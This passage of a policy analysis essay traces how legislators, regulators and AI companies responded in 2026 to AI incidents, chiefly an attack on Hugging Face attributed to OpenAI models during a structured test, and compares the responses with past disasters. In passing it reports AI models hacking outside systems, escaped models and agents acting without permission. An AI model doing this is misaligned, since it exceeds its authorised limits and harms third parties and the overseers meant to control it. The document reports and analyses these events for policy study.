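The bill cites the Hugging Face attack as an example, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside the two companies could have known about the attack. The bill would require companies to report only certain events outside structured testing, such as those causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Hugging Face attack began during a structured test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it. As with the drug law of 1962, legislators used an event to promote a policy that did not quite fit it.

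By September the Senate had several competing proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would legally require AI companies to take care to avoid harm and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators expected none of these bills to advance.

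Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop. The attempt failed, according to the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A Republican objection then stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). On 29 September, the day of the accord, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that talks between the parties had stalled.

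*Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans, but that members of each party disagreed widely among themselves. Time was also short. Two weeks before the talks stalled, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) gave Congress almost no chance of acting before the midterm elections, which meant that Kingdon's policy window was closing less than two months after OpenAI's disclosure.

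The midterm elections may create another opportunity to legislate. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. AI decided few races, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, but the results made strong AI legislation much more likely. Trump could still veto it.

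### Europe and China

The European Union had binding rules before either incident. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious dangers and report serious incidents. The act had already set 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, as the date from which the European Commission could fine them. The law is a clear case of legislators acting before an AI disaster, but its value in this kind of incident is uncertain. Peter Wallich, a former official at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation does not cover models that companies use only internally.

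China also had rules in place. Since 2023 it has required companies to submit public chatbots to regulators before launch. In July 2025 the government proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and in September a technical framework from Chinese standards officials listed loss of control among AI's dangers.

These measures show that both governments had noticed some of the danger, but they came too early to be responses to the incidents. The comparison with an alien invasion suggests a united response, which would require new joint action by the United States and China. The White House accord includes no foreign government or company.

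### What the companies asked for

The people who run AI companies are elites too, and some of them asked for more than their government gave them. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of 28 July says that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

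akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that evening. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Among them were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough estimate, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

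The many signatories did not fully agree with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments some of them published. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Nate Soares, by contrast, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's escaped models or the end of humanity.

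It is also uncertain how much the Hugging Face attack had to do with the statement, which does not mention it. The organisers gathered more than a thousand signatures within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, so they had probably started before the disclosure. Krueger told Nolan that many signatories probably felt a general unease that had several causes. Still, the attack helped the statement get attention. On 4 August, Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited both when he called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

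The accord calls on companies to check their models, but it doesn't provide a way to slow development or set up an international effort, both of which the companies had requested. Their requests continued on 23 September, when Altman and other heads of AI companies urged the United Nations to regulate the technology.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that the two men suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

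Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Relying on it could also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success and can make it more capable without improving its perplexity.

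This exchange is good evidence that rivals can discuss restraint before a disaster. It also shows that they are far from an agreement, because they do not yet have a measure they both trust. Governments that agreed to limit nuclear tests could at least detect an atmospheric explosion from outside the country that set it off.

### What the responses were meant to prevent

The table gives the main responses in order, with the reasons that their authors gave.

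| Response | Date | Status | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on testing models before release | Early June | Voluntary | Cyberattack and national security |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | June | Binding for two weeks | Cyberattack |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Bill | Loss of control |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July | Request | Loss of control, competition between companies and countries |
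| Australian AI safety law | Planned for 2027 | Not yet introduced | AI agents acting without permission |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary | Cyberattack, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | 30 November | Proposal | Loss of control |

Officials and companies mostly talked about cyberattacks and loss of control, while candidates talked about jobs, electricity bills and children. If Congress passes a law on loss of control in 2027, it may pass because of support from people who were worried about something else. That would be consistent with Kingdon's account of how laws pass.

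Rivalry with China came up mainly as a reason for caution about regulation. Nolan reports a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. The employees asked for an international effort because of the same rivalry, which a slowdown covering only American companies would not remove.

### Predictions and events

The last column gives a rough judgement of how well each prediction fits events up to early December 2026.

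| Comparison | Prediction | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial accidents | No binding law until people die | Congress passed no AI safety law after the incidents, but the EU and several states already had laws | Good for Congress, poor elsewhere |
| Alien invasion | Early restraint and cooperation between rivals | Company leaders and staff asked for both, but the accord promises neither | Good for notice, poor for action |
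| Nuclear weapons | Early attention, then a race | Mythos alarmed security officials, and concern for America's lead delayed an order | Fairly good |
| Pandemics | Fast emergency measures, then neglect | Australia closed its portal and Senate talks stalled, but the White House set new deadlines in December | Too early to tell |
| Ordinary technologies | Familiar rules and occasional overreach | Companies promised audits and board committees, and the president restricted two models without Congress | Good |

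These judgements are weak evidence, because the predictions overlap. Suppose someone who expects governments to wait until people die before acting would have given an 80% chance that Congress would pass no law by December, and someone who expects early action would have given 60%, since Congress is slow. After the Senate's failure to act, a reader who had thought the two views equally likely should raise the probability of the first only from 50% to about 57%, which is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6).

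It had also been less than five months since OpenAI's disclosure. At the same point after the seven disasters listed earlier, from the *Moselle* to the *Exxon Valdez*, governments had adopted only two of the seven measures, both steamboat acts. The American ban on funding dangerous pathogen research came more than five years after the pandemic began. An observer who judged those cases this early would have been wrong about most of them.

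Other developments in 2026 also make it impossible to isolate the effect of the incidents. Mythos had already alarmed officials, an election was coming, and AI was improving quickly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face attack might not lead to regulation by itself, but officials had now experienced several such shocks. Counting Australia, Europe and the United States as separate cases would not help much, because they were responding to the same few companies and often to the same news.

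The incidents were also too mild to test the most important predictions. They killed nobody and endangered no leader's life. The Australian government responded to the loss of some health statistics that it later published.
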